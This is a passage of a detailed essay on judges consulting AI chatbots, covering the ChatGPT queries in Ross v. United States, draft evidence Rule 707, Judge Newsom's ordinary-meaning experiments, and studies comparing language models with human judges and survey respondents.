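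Defenders of judicial chatbot use can fairly compare it to the way judges have looked things up for centuries, but the older tools support different conclusions.

Dictionaries mostly help with the meaning of words, which the next section covers. Maps are a closer parallel. Daniel Capra, the reporter who drafts federal evidence rules for the committee, told its May 2026 meeting that courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps. Anyone can open the same map and measure the same road, so the company's lawyer could quickly show that the judge had the wrong address. But the company might have good reasons to dispute the estimated driving time on a Monday morning two years ago, because that estimate depends on a model of traffic.

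Search engines are the weakest precedent. Opinion 478 restricts what judges may look up with them, so a judge who searches for disputed facts is breaking an existing rule. Search engines also used to return a list of pages for the judge to choose from and read. Many now put an AI answer at the top, as some of the lawyers described earlier discovered, so a judge who avoids chatbots can still read a model's answer without meaning to. With either tool, she needs to open the underlying page before believing the answer.

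### Ross v. United States

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), three judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals discussed these problems openly. On September 4, 2023, the temperature in Washington reached 98°F, a record for the date. Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes with all four windows open three to five inches. A passerby, Zachary Vasile, heard constant barking and called for help. Firefighters forced a window down and freed the dog more than half an hour before Ross returned.

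Prosecutors charged Ross with animal cruelty, and a judge tried the case without a jury. He took judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout of the day's temperature, a good example of the procedure because the source is official and anyone can check it. But nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. Aristides Torres, an animal control officer, testified that the dog, Cinnamon, "looked fine" when he arrived, but that staying longer "could definitely have been fatal". The judge convicted Ross, saying that nobody needed an expert to know that a dog in a hot car lacks protection from the weather.

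On February 20, 2025, the appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. Judge Shanker wrote that the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that Cinnamon showed signs of heat distress. In earlier cases, the court had refused to let jurors infer from common sense that a working ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 (*Long*), and had required evidence that the conditions would make the particular dog suffer (*Jordan*). The car had its windows open and seemed to be in the shade, so a reasonable fact-finder had to have doubts.

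Judge Deahl dissented. He wrote that the footage showed the car facing into the sun with very little shade, and that Torres had answered more than 50 calls about dogs in cars. He thought everybody knows cars get dangerously hot. To test that belief, he asked ChatGPT about Cinnamon's situation and about *Jordan*, in which someone had left a German shepherd in the cold. The majority responded with a query of its own about the Dodge, and Deahl replied with two more.

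| Who asked | What the prompt described | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deahl | "a dog in a car", windows down a few inches, 80 minutes, 98°F outside | Yes, "very harmful" |
| Deahl | A German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F | It depends on several factors |
| Majority | The 2012 value of a clean, working 2002 Intrepid without significant dents | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
| Deahl | Whether the Intrepid was worth over $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Probably, but there are doubts about mileage, condition and other factors |
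| Deahl | Whether 80 minutes in a car at 98°F raised a strong likelihood of harm "beyond a reasonable doubt" | "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt" |

Deahl argued that ChatGPT's answers matched the law because they were certain about the hot car and doubtful about the German shepherd in the cold. The majority argued that ChatGPT's answer about the Dodge was just as certain, though the court had found the evidence in that case insufficient. Both sides doubted that ChatGPT is a good guide to common knowledge. Deahl pointed out that it can also name the forty-first element in the periodic table, which is not common knowledge.

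### How the prompts shaped the answers

The two Dodge queries concern the same car, but the answers support opposite sides. The majority asked for a price and got one, while Deahl asked how certain the price was and got a list of reasons for doubt. Neither answer is obviously false. The legal phrase in Deahl's prompt invited a hedged answer in legal language, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT weighed the evidence against the criminal standard of proof.

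Deahl's first dog prompt has a more serious problem. It asked about "a dog", but *Jordan* required proof about this dog on this occasion. The prompt left out the shade, Cinnamon's breed and Torres's remark that she looked fine after more than half an hour in the car. Adding "parked in the shade" would not have made the prompt neutral, because Deahl believed the car was mostly in the sun. The judges disagreed about what the footage showed, so any description of the car would have favored one side's view.

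A fuller prompt would probably still have produced a warning, and probably a correct one. But ChatGPT also answered that a car can pass 120°F within minutes on such a day, giving a specific figure without a source for the fact the prosecution had failed to prove. Deahl had his three law clerks repeat the query, and each got an answer beginning with "Yes". This shows that the answer was stable for that wording, but not how a different description would have changed it.

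The majority's other lookups were easier to check. Shanker cited a Department of Energy web page for the claim that air directly under trees can be 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and suggested that the car might therefore have been only 73°F inside. A reader who opens the page can see that this inference is weak, because the temperature of shaded air is not the temperature inside a parked car. Shanker also cited dog-care websites on fur and barking. He used these sources to show that common sense can be wrong, and wrote that the court did not rely on any of them and that adversarial testing at trial might have debunked them.

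Neither opinion needed ChatGPT to reach its result. Deahl called his query "color commentary" and said he would have explored the dangers if his dissent had any force as precedent. Publishing the prompts and answers let readers criticize them. But the court decided the case on written briefs, and nothing in the opinions suggests that Ross or the prosecutors saw the queries before the decision. If either Dodge query had affected the result, the parties could have responded only by asking the court to reconsider.

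Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about the risks, mainly those to confidentiality. The court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before argument. If a judge uploads the briefs earlier to a tool that trains on its users' data, someone with access to that data might learn who is on the panel. Drafting a decision with such a tool could leak the court's private deliberations, and uploading unredacted records could expose Social Security numbers or children's names. Tools with strong privacy protections could avoid these leaks. Howard also noted that bias in a system might raise questions about judges' duty to be impartial, and that ignorance of the technology would be a weak excuse.

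Howard found no leak of the court's confidential information in *Ross*, because Deahl's question was too general to reveal anything about the case. He praised both colleagues for using the tool to think harder without delegating the decision. But that generality also made the answer a poor guide to Cinnamon's situation. A prompt describing the car, the shade and the officer's testimony would have been more useful, but it would have disclosed more and included contested facts. Howard discussed several ethics rules but not the one against independent investigation.

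### Where common knowledge fits

Fact-finders may use common sense without telling anyone. Deahl observed that nobody at Ross's trial proved, or needed to prove, that a dog is an "animal". A party offers evidence openly, so the other side can attack it, and a judge who takes judicial notice names the fact, so the parties can object. A judge who uses common knowledge doesn't have to disclose it, although an appeals court may later decide, as in *Ross*, that she used it to fill a gap that needed proof.

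Judges can use common knowledge without announcing it because everyone in the courtroom is supposed to share it already. Ross's lawyer could predict that the judge knew cars get hot, and could argue about the open windows, but she could not predict that a chatbot would give a figure of 120°F. Information a judge gets from a model is new to the case, so the reason for letting it in unannounced no longer applies.

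In May 2026, Furman reports, the federal evidence committee voted to seek public comment on an amendment that would let judges consider "common knowledge and experience" when deciding whether evidence is relevant. Relevance is a low bar, and the amendment would not let common knowledge replace proof of a crime.

The prosecution in *Ross* had better options, but by the time of the appeal it was too late to use them. Someone could have put a thermometer in the car, or the prosecutor could have asked the trial judge to take judicial notice of published measurements of temperatures in parked cars. The defense could then have answered that the test cars had closed windows or stood in full sun.

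### The exception in draft Rule 707

The May 2026 draft of Rule 707, which would usually require an expert to support AI output offered as evidence, exempts "facts that may be judicially noticed under Rule 201". Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps. If a court would accept the distance without proof, requiring an expert on the software makes little sense.

The rule's text exempts a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute. But under the committee's draft note, the rule does not apply if "the reliability of an AI process" is subject to judicial notice, so the note exempts whatever a well-regarded system produces.

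The difference could matter greatly to a defendant whom facial recognition software has matched to a man in a blurry night-time video. No judge could take judicial notice that the man is the defendant, because that is the central dispute. Under the text, the prosecutor would therefore need to meet Rule 707. Under the note, the prosecutor could ask the judge to take judicial notice that the software is reliable, perhaps by citing a government test on clear passport photographs. If the judge agreed, the match would be exempt from the whole rule, including the expert requirement and the duty to warn the defense in advance. The defense could ask to be heard under Rule 201, but it might not know in time that it needed to.

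Courts should follow the text when a note conflicts with it, but lawyers will have a reason to argue for the note. Read literally, the exception has almost no effect, because a party who gets a fact judicially noticed doesn't need to offer AI output to prove it. A lawyer could therefore argue that the drafters must have meant something more.

NACA (2026), an association of consumer lawyers, complained that the committee gave no examples in its earlier draft of when a court might take judicial notice that machine output is reliable. The new note has none either, and the Google Maps example appears only in the minutes. At the May meeting, the Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said judicial notice was too subjective to reliably exempt accepted technologies, though the department would prefer to have no Rule 707 at all. Andrea Roth replied that courts would settle on the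 appropriate technologies after a transition period.

That may work for maps, but it is less promising for language models, whose reliability varies with the task and the version. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court gave the laws of thermodynamics as an example of scientific theories firm enough for judicial notice. The committee could close the gap by deleting the sentence about processes, or by limiting the exception to output that a party can confirm from a source that would itself qualify under Rule 201.

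### What a judge should do instead

Suppose the refrigeration company argues that the bakery's cold room stayed cool on Saturday because the weather was freezing. No witness has said how cold it was outside, and the judge wants to know.

The judge should first decide whether she needs the fact and whether she may take judicial notice of it. She can usually take notice of an outdoor temperature reading, but not of the temperature inside the cold room, even if a chatbot gives a confident estimate. If she then uses a chatbot, she should ask only where to find the official readings and leave the dispute out of the prompt.

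Next she opens the weather agency's record herself, checks the station, date and units, and saves a copy. She sends it to both sides with a short order stating the exact fact she proposes to notice, such as that the temperature at the county airport stayed below −5°C all Saturday, and why it might matter. A week is probably enough time for objections. Rule 201 does not require her to give this warning unprompted, but without it the parties have little chance to use their right to be heard.

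The bakery might object that the airport is 20 miles away, or that its cold room shares a wall with the ovens. If the distance makes the reading doubtful, the judge should decline to take judicial notice of it and ask for evidence. The ovens don't affect the outdoor temperature, so she can still take notice of the reading and leave the parties to prove what it meant for the butter. Her opinion should then cite the agency, station and date, and link to the saved copy, so that an appeals court can check the fact without asking a chatbot.

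A judge who has already read a chatbot's answer on a disputed point should disclose the answer to the parties and let them respond. Rule 2.9(B) requires this when a judge inadvertently receives an improper private communication about a case, and the same remedy makes sense here even if a chatbot's answer doesn't count as one.

None of this will tell her whether the butter was usable, because no source settles that for this particular stock. She can tell both sides that the evidence on that point is thin and invite them to add to it. If neither does, the bakery loses the point, because it has the burden of proving its loss.

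## Asking a model what words mean

The judge in the bakery's case had a second question for the chatbot, about what people ordinarily mean by "promptly". The rules that bar her from asking whether the butter was usable don't clearly bar the second question.

### Why courts look for ordinary meaning

American judges usually assume that a law or contract uses words in their everyday sense unless something in it points to a technical one. People who have to follow a text read it in the everyday sense, so an unexpected meaning would hold them to terms they could not have known about. At a Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle disputes over everyday meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Courts rarely do this and instead consult dictionaries or, occasionally, a corpus, a large searchable collection of texts that shows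 how people use a word.

Interpreting a text is legal reasoning, which a judge may do on her own. Rule 201 and the ban on private investigation cover facts about the particular case, not how people generally use a word like "promptly." Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it doesn't apply when a judge consults a dictionary.

But how people use a word is also a fact about the world, and a measurement of it can be wrong. If the bakery paid a linguist to survey the public and testify about "promptly", her testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702. The judge can answer the same question from a dictionary or a chatbot without applying any test of reliability.

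### Judge Newsom's two experiments

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, first suggested consulting chatbots about meaning in a separate opinion in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a customer, and his insurer refused to defend him in a lawsuit over a child's injury. The policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word, and the trial judge concluded from several dictionaries that the trampoline didn't qualify.

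Newsom found the dictionaries less helpful. Limiting landscaping to natural improvements would leave out walkways, and limiting it to decorative ones would leave out regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted the instinct. So a law clerk asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer described changing an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths and fences among the examples. ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. Google's Bard answered that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and was ultimately "a matter of opinion".

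The queries did not affect the result. Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. Newsom decided afterwards that the general question was better, because a model should show how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and not decide the case. In *Snell*, though, the general question had produced another broad definition, and a judge would still have had to decide whether a trampoline fell within it.

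*United States v. Deleon* (September 2024) concerned a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier. The trial judge gave him a longer sentence for having "physically restrained" a victim, and the appeals court affirmed because its earlier decisions required it to. Rosenbaum (2024), another judge on the panel, argued in a concurring opinion that those decisions were wrong, since pointing a gun does not bind or confine anyone's body. Newsom agreed with her. She had combined dictionary definitions of the two words. He knew of no good dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude what it meant.

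When Newsom put the same question to Claude twice, the answers differed slightly. This bothered him, because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. He then asked free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, using a new chat each time, and published all 30 answers. He found a "common core" in them, that physical restraint requires tangible force through bodily contact or some object. His clerk also tried an OpenAI model with the temperature at zero, and its answer distinguished physical measures from "verbal commands or psychological tactics". Newsom came to see the small variations as a strength. He reasoned that if millions of people were asked on the street what the phrase meant, they would also word their answers differently around a shared core.

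Ten answers from one model are ten draws from the same set of probabilities. They show how consistently the model gives an answer, but not how many people would agree with it.

The core is also less solid on the point judges dispute. One of Claude's ten answers gave blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, which requires neither touching nor tying anyone. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five federal appeals courts require more than a pointed gun and an order, while five, including her own, do not. In two of the cases she cites from courts that read the phrase broadly, the robbers had also blocked a victim's path or the bank's doors. Judges on either side of that split could find some support in the 30 answers.

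### The case for asking

Newsom's main argument is that models are trained on text ranging from novels to comment threads, so their predictions should reflect how ordinary people write. Models can also use context to tell the bat in an attic from the one a baseball player swings, and they can explain phrases that no dictionary lists.

A chatbot is also cheap. Newsom's queries in *Snell* cost him nothing, but judges don't have the time or money to survey the public.

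Newsom also thinks the method could be more transparent than current practice. A judge may look at six dictionaries and quote the two that suit her, usually without explaining the choice. Newsom published his questions and the answers. But this is a reason to publish the research whatever the tool. A judge could just as easily list every dictionary she opened, and readers could check the entries.

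Newsom acknowledged several weaknesses. People with little internet access contribute less to the training text, and a model may miss regional meanings. In parts of the American South a "toboggan" is a knitted cap, but when Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it described only a sled. Courts also want the meaning a word had when the legal text was adopted, which could be 1868, but a chatbot draws on text from many periods.

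### Predicting a missing contract term

In 2024, law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use models to interpret contracts, an approach they call generative interpretation. James Grimmelmann and two other scholars objected that no experiment could show whether the method works, because legal meaning has no answer key. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman created an answer key by hiding a clause in a real contract and asking readers to predict what it provided.

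One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper. The researchers invented a dispute in which he canceled a show after a fall, and asked whether the agency could still collect its commission. They hid the clause that answered the question, which said the agency could collect unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers. Across three contracts, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 88% of the time. In a second test on 119 recent commercial contracts, the same models scored 87%. Most of those contracts became public after two of the models had finished training, and those two did equally well on them, so memorization of the contracts doesn't explain the result.

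Much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually say. Given only the titles of the first three contracts, they scored 68%. When the researchers rewrote each contract to favor the other side, the models scored 60%. In the larger test, they recovered 94% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual market or legal rule but only 60% of those that departed from it. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Checking several models against each other, as Newsom had recommended, protects against errors peculiar to one model but not against assumptions the models share.

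The experiment measures how well a model can predict a clause that a drafter actually wrote, which is narrower than ordinary meaning. Arbel and Hoffman accept that it is little evidence about cases where the parties disagreed or wanted to leave the point open. "Promptly" could easily be such a case, because a repairer who won't promise weekend visits and a baker who won't pay extra for them can both sign a contract that uses the word.

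The judge could still use their broader point that the rest of a contract contains more evidence than courts assume. If the bakery's contract sets a higher rate for weekend calls, the parties probably expected some weekend calls. She can find that clause by reading the contract, or she can ask a model to look for such clauses and then read them herself.

Arbel and Hoffman also distinguish three uses of a model in chambers. Asking a model how people use "landscaping" is close to consulting a dictionary, and they would have the judge disclose the tool, the query and how much weight she gave the answer. If she runs the contract through a model to learn what these parties intended, she has "in substance, commissioned an expert report" that nobody can cross-examine. They would require her either to tell the parties beforehand which model, prompt and settings she will use, or to appoint a neutral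 expert. They advise against the third use, having the model draft the decision.

A single follow-up question can turn the first use into the second, as it did when Newsom moved from asking about "landscaping" to asking about the trampoline. Even the first use is open to dispute. In 2015 the Utah Supreme Court's majority criticized a fellow justice for searching a corpus on his own initiative, which it considered unfair to the parties.

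### How wording and training change the answer

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of models on ordinary meaning in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 short disputes over insurance policies, each about the meaning of an everyday word or phrase, and worded the question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no?", reversed the options to "no or yes?", asked whether the customer was *not* covered, and asked whether the model disagreed that he was covered. A model that understood the policy would reach the same conclusion every time.

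In all but nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, the model's conclusion changed with the wording at least once. This figure understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, partly because some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were fully consistent only a third of the time.

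A more basic finding undercuts Newsom's argument about training data. The researchers tested several models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, one of Meta's Llama models found the customer covered in 80 of the 138 disputes. After tuning, it found coverage in none. Google's Gemma rose from 39 to 131. Both versions of each model had learned from the same vast body of ordinary writing, but their conclusions depended heavily on the tuning.

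Purushothama and colleagues also doubt that a model draws on its training text in the way Newsom imagined. A chatbot asked to define "landscaping" probably imitates what people have written about the word, in dictionaries and online arguments, instead of summarizing how they use it. If so, a judge who consults both a chatbot and a dictionary may be counting the dictionary's definition twice.

Most of the 15 models were small, and all are now old. Newer ones are probably steadier, but not on every question. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, gave GPT-4.1 and other models 2,000 rewordings of each of five disputes from appeals. He concluded that the models were unreliable. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his figures for GPT-4.1 and found that its verdict flipped in at most 3% of rewordings for two of the disputes and 2% to 9% for another. For the remaining two, it flipped in roughly 30% to 50%,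 depending on how one determines the model's verdict.

These numbers give both sides some support. They suggest that a model can answer consistently about one contested phrase and split almost evenly on another, and a judge who asks only once cannot tell which is happening. She could find out by asking the question in many different wordings. If the answer changes in a third of them, she shouldn't cite it.

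### Models compared with people

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong about how people use words. The 138 insurance disputes came from an earlier study in which more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States gave their answers, about 30 for each dispute. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who thought the customer was covered with the probability each model gave to that answer. The closest match came from GPT-4 on the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers. With a cutoff chosen to fit the survey results, it predicted the majority's view in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "covered".

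In one dispute where GPT-4 differed sharply from the people surveyed, an insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". An artist filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracked, and paint ran through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did. The prompt had told it to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. The people surveyed may have rejected coverage because paint isn't water. A judge who asks a model about one phrase can make the same mistake, because she has decided which words matter before asking.

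Defenders reply that people disagree with each other too. In part of Choi's study, models and people answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, while the three models were 20 to 24 points away. They see this as a defense of the models, since a judge's own intuition is also imperfect. But it means that on those questions a model was about as good a guide to public opinion as one person picked at random, which is little help to a judge who already has her own opinion and wants to learn the public's.

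Some results are more encouraging. Johannes Kruse gave AI agents the demographic profiles of survey respondents and, according to Arbel and Hoffman, accurately simulated 2,835 people's answers about ordinary meaning. This method rightly aims to capture a range of opinion instead of a single definition, but it requires care and technical skill that a judge typing into a chatbot won't bring.

### Simulating a reasonable person

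Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a Pepsi commercial had jokingly offered as a prize. The judge dismissed his suit, ruling that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. She had no evidence of how viewers, many of them teenagers, understood it.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes asking simulated people. Software can open thousands of separate sessions with a model, with no memory of one another. Arbel randomly assigned each session one version of a story, as a psychologist would assign volunteers, and compared the groups' answers. Because no session saw both versions, the model could not adjust its answers to look consistent or to fit what the researcher seemed to want.

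With about 10,000 simulated judgments, he reproduced the main patterns of three published studies of people. When judging carelessness, the models gave more weight to what others normally do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, though textbooks stress the cost. They treated a lie about the basic nature of a transaction as more damaging to consent than lies that mattered more to the person deceived. They also rated hidden contract fees as more enforceable than fair. The models were less reliable on the size of these effects, exaggerating some and understating others. So a simulation might correctly show that people care about a warning label but be wrong about how much difference the label makes.

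Arbel wants judges to use the results like a dictionary, as a reference they may depart from if they give reasons. Litigants who can't afford a mock jury could also use them, which seems safer because a bad simulation would harm only the person who relied on it.

Courts have a harder problem, because "reasonable" doesn't always mean "typical". In 1932 Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but that common practice is "strictly" never the measure of it. A judge who relied on a model's simulation of public opinion about carelessness might replace the legal test with a popular one. If she did the same with hidden fees, she might enforce them mainly because consumers are used to losing.

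A simulation also needs a description of the case, and the judge who writes it has to choose which facts to include. The judges in *Ross* met the same difficulty when they asked ChatGPT about a dog in a hot car.

### Publishing a query that others can repeat

Newsom published his question, the date, the models' versions and all 30 answers, which is more than most judges do with dictionaries. But he had used free websites and couldn't find out their default settings. For someone else to repeat a query about meaning, the court would need to publish the same records that the bakery's owner needed for her lost-profits estimate: the full conversation, the model's version and settings, and every answer. It would also need to publish:

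- the date, and whether the judge used a public chatbot or the developer's interface;
- any standing instructions the model received;
- whether the model could search the web, where it might find coverage of the dispute itself;
- the wordings and models the judge tried and dropped.

A withdrawn version is less of a problem if the judge uses a model with downloadable weights, because the court can keep a copy.

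Publication alone doesn't prevent what Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping", which means rewording a question until the model gives the answer one wants. A judge can reduce the risk by writing several versions of the question, including at least one framed the opposite way, before she sees any answers. She could also send them to the parties before running them.

The parties could then run the same prompts and add their own. In the bakery's case, the company might ask the model whether a repairer who comes on the next business day has come promptly, while the bakery might ask about one who leaves a cold room broken from Friday night until Monday afternoon. Each side can argue that the other's question is loaded, or that "promptly" has a special meaning among refrigeration companies. Either could pay for a survey of real people, and the judge could appoint a neutral expert under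 Rule 706. Even if the parties first learn of the query from the final opinion, publishing the details would help them on appeal, where the court can decide the contract's meaning afresh.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that companies could include a contract clause naming the model that courts should consult. Neither side could then pick a favorable model after a dispute began. This seems reasonable between two large companies. But when one side writes the contract and the other merely accepts it, the writer could test different wording on the named model until the predictions favored its side.

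If a chatbot gives opposite answers to the two sides' questions about "promptly," that is some evidence that the word is ambiguous. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy in the customer's favor. If a term is ambiguous in an ordinary contract like the bakery's, the parties can usually bring evidence of what they meant, such as their emails before signing or how quickly the company had come on earlier weekends. The judge would learn more about this contract from that evidence than from a chatbot.

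## Weighing arguments and drafting decisions with a model

After settling what "promptly" means, a judge still has to decide who wins. She could upload both briefs and the trial transcript to a model and ask for a recommendation or a complete draft opinion. Few federal judges seem to do this yet. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that less than 5% of the judges who use AI use it to inform decisions or to edit and draft documents. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) expects that overloaded courts will be unable to resist using models this way, since a model can now draft a competent ruling from the briefs.

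### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. He appealed, arguing that the prosecution had to prove he had specifically directed his help toward those crimes.

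Half of the participants received an earlier decision that rejected this requirement, which pointed toward upholding the conviction. The other half received one that imposed it, which pointed toward reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the general's character, which should not have affected the legal question. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

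The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant general, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. The students followed the precedent and ignored the general's character. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, and its answers resembled the students'. When the general was sympathetic and the precedent was against him, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, though it had apparently influenced them. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their decision, which GPT-4o never did, but the judges had only an hour.

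GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than this suggests. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported that result, but still did so in about three-quarters of the runs when the precedent supported reversal. The students did so about 60% of the time. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leans toward affirming because appeals courts usually affirm.

They also tried to steer GPT-4o. Telling it that real judges respond to sympathy did not make its answers depend on the general's character. They then told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do, and sometimes should, depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons. It still upheld the sympathetic general's conviction, but justified the result on policy grounds. A judge who asks a model to reconsider a draft from another angle may likewise get the same conclusion with new reasons, and mistake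 that for confirmation.

Posner and Saran repeated their test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with several newer models. In 12 of 14 repeats, the answers were closer to the students' than to the judges', but the gap from the students was sometimes still large. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from theirs by an average of 33 percentage points. At one temperature setting, GPT-4.1 was more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent pointed toward reversal.

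The general's character affected the results of four of the eight tests in which a model read every document in full, once in the unexpected direction. It affected none of the seven that used summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran think summarizing removed the cues about his character. But they also say those cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so differences between the models seem a more likely explanation.

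### A car accident and a disputed answer key

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) answered the complaint that a war crimes case is unlike a judge's normal work by using a new case, which Klerman and Spamann had designed and given to 61 federal judges. In this case, a passenger is severely injured in a friend's car, and her losses for pain and similar harms come to $750,000. In the experiment, Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap. The crash happened in one of those states, and both friends lived in the other.

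The judge has to decide which state's law applies. If the suit is in Wyoming, a fixed rule requires the law of the place where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived.

In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the answer marked correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and GPT-4o scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the friends lived, even when Wyoming's rule required the opposite.

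The comparison makes the judges look worse than they were. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, and they made 26 of the 29 decisions that departed from the answer key. Posner and Saran doubt that the key is right for that version, because the South Dakota standard leaves judges some discretion. But in 14 of those 26 decisions, the judge relied on where the two people lived by the time of the suit, when the legally relevant fact is where they lived at the time of the accident. Discretion doesn't excuse that plain mistake, though the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

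Some judges may also have been avoiding the cap. Only 31% chose Kansas law, when 46% should have under the answer key. Two judges with the Wyoming version openly invoked a public policy exception to get around the cap.

### Following the law and judging well

Posner and Saran don't conclude that models make better judges. In the earlier paper, they argue mainly that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that few people think law students would be better judges than experienced judges. This proves less than they suggest, because students may be better at one part of the job, such as applying a test from an unfamiliar precedent within an hour, and much worse at parts the experiment left out, such as deciding whether to believe a witness.

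Their other argument is stronger. Legal rules are incomplete, and a judge sometimes has good reason to read one narrowly. Many judges think damage caps are unfair to badly injured people, and 14 state supreme courts have struck such caps down. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges took part in the accident experiment. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the answer key called for it, which was correct under the law it received, but a court that always did the same would not have struck down the cap.

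But a judge who departs from a rule without admitting it gives the losing party no stated reason to challenge. The general's lawyers could not have appealed on the ground that the judges disliked him, because no opinion mentioned that dislike. A party could reasonably prefer GPT-5's predictability.

A judge who uses a model to draft faces a narrower risk. Suppose an earlier decision held that a repairer who came to fix an office printer on the next business day had come promptly. A model's draft may simply apply that decision to the bakery. A judge working from the briefs might stop to consider that dough, unlike paper, spoils. She could still think of this while reading the draft, but a smooth paragraph applying the precedent gives her no reason to stop and consider it.

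### Models and the better advocate

Neither experiment varied how well each side argued, though in real cases one side often has a much better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of the arguments affects a model's answer. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side.

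Suttle and Lillis then asked 20 model set-ups to act as the judge. These included large and small models, often the same model at two reasoning settings. Each set-up read the facts and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and named a winner. Advocates were assigned sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

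The advocate's quality made a difference in every set-up. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model judged. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the range in that pairing was 66% to 79%.

A judge should respond to good arguments, so a low score isn't necessarily better. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when run with minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its answer in 58% of trials. It was hard to sway mainly because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

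Swapping the order also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer in 11% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in as many as 18%. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time at one setting, so two identical prompts would name different winners in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Ordinary variation may therefore account for all of its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so the order probably did affect its answers.

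The judging models responded somewhat to the substance of the arguments. In all eight comparisons, advocates that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat copies of themselves that had not, though mostly by small margins. But the judging models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are also a weak benchmark.

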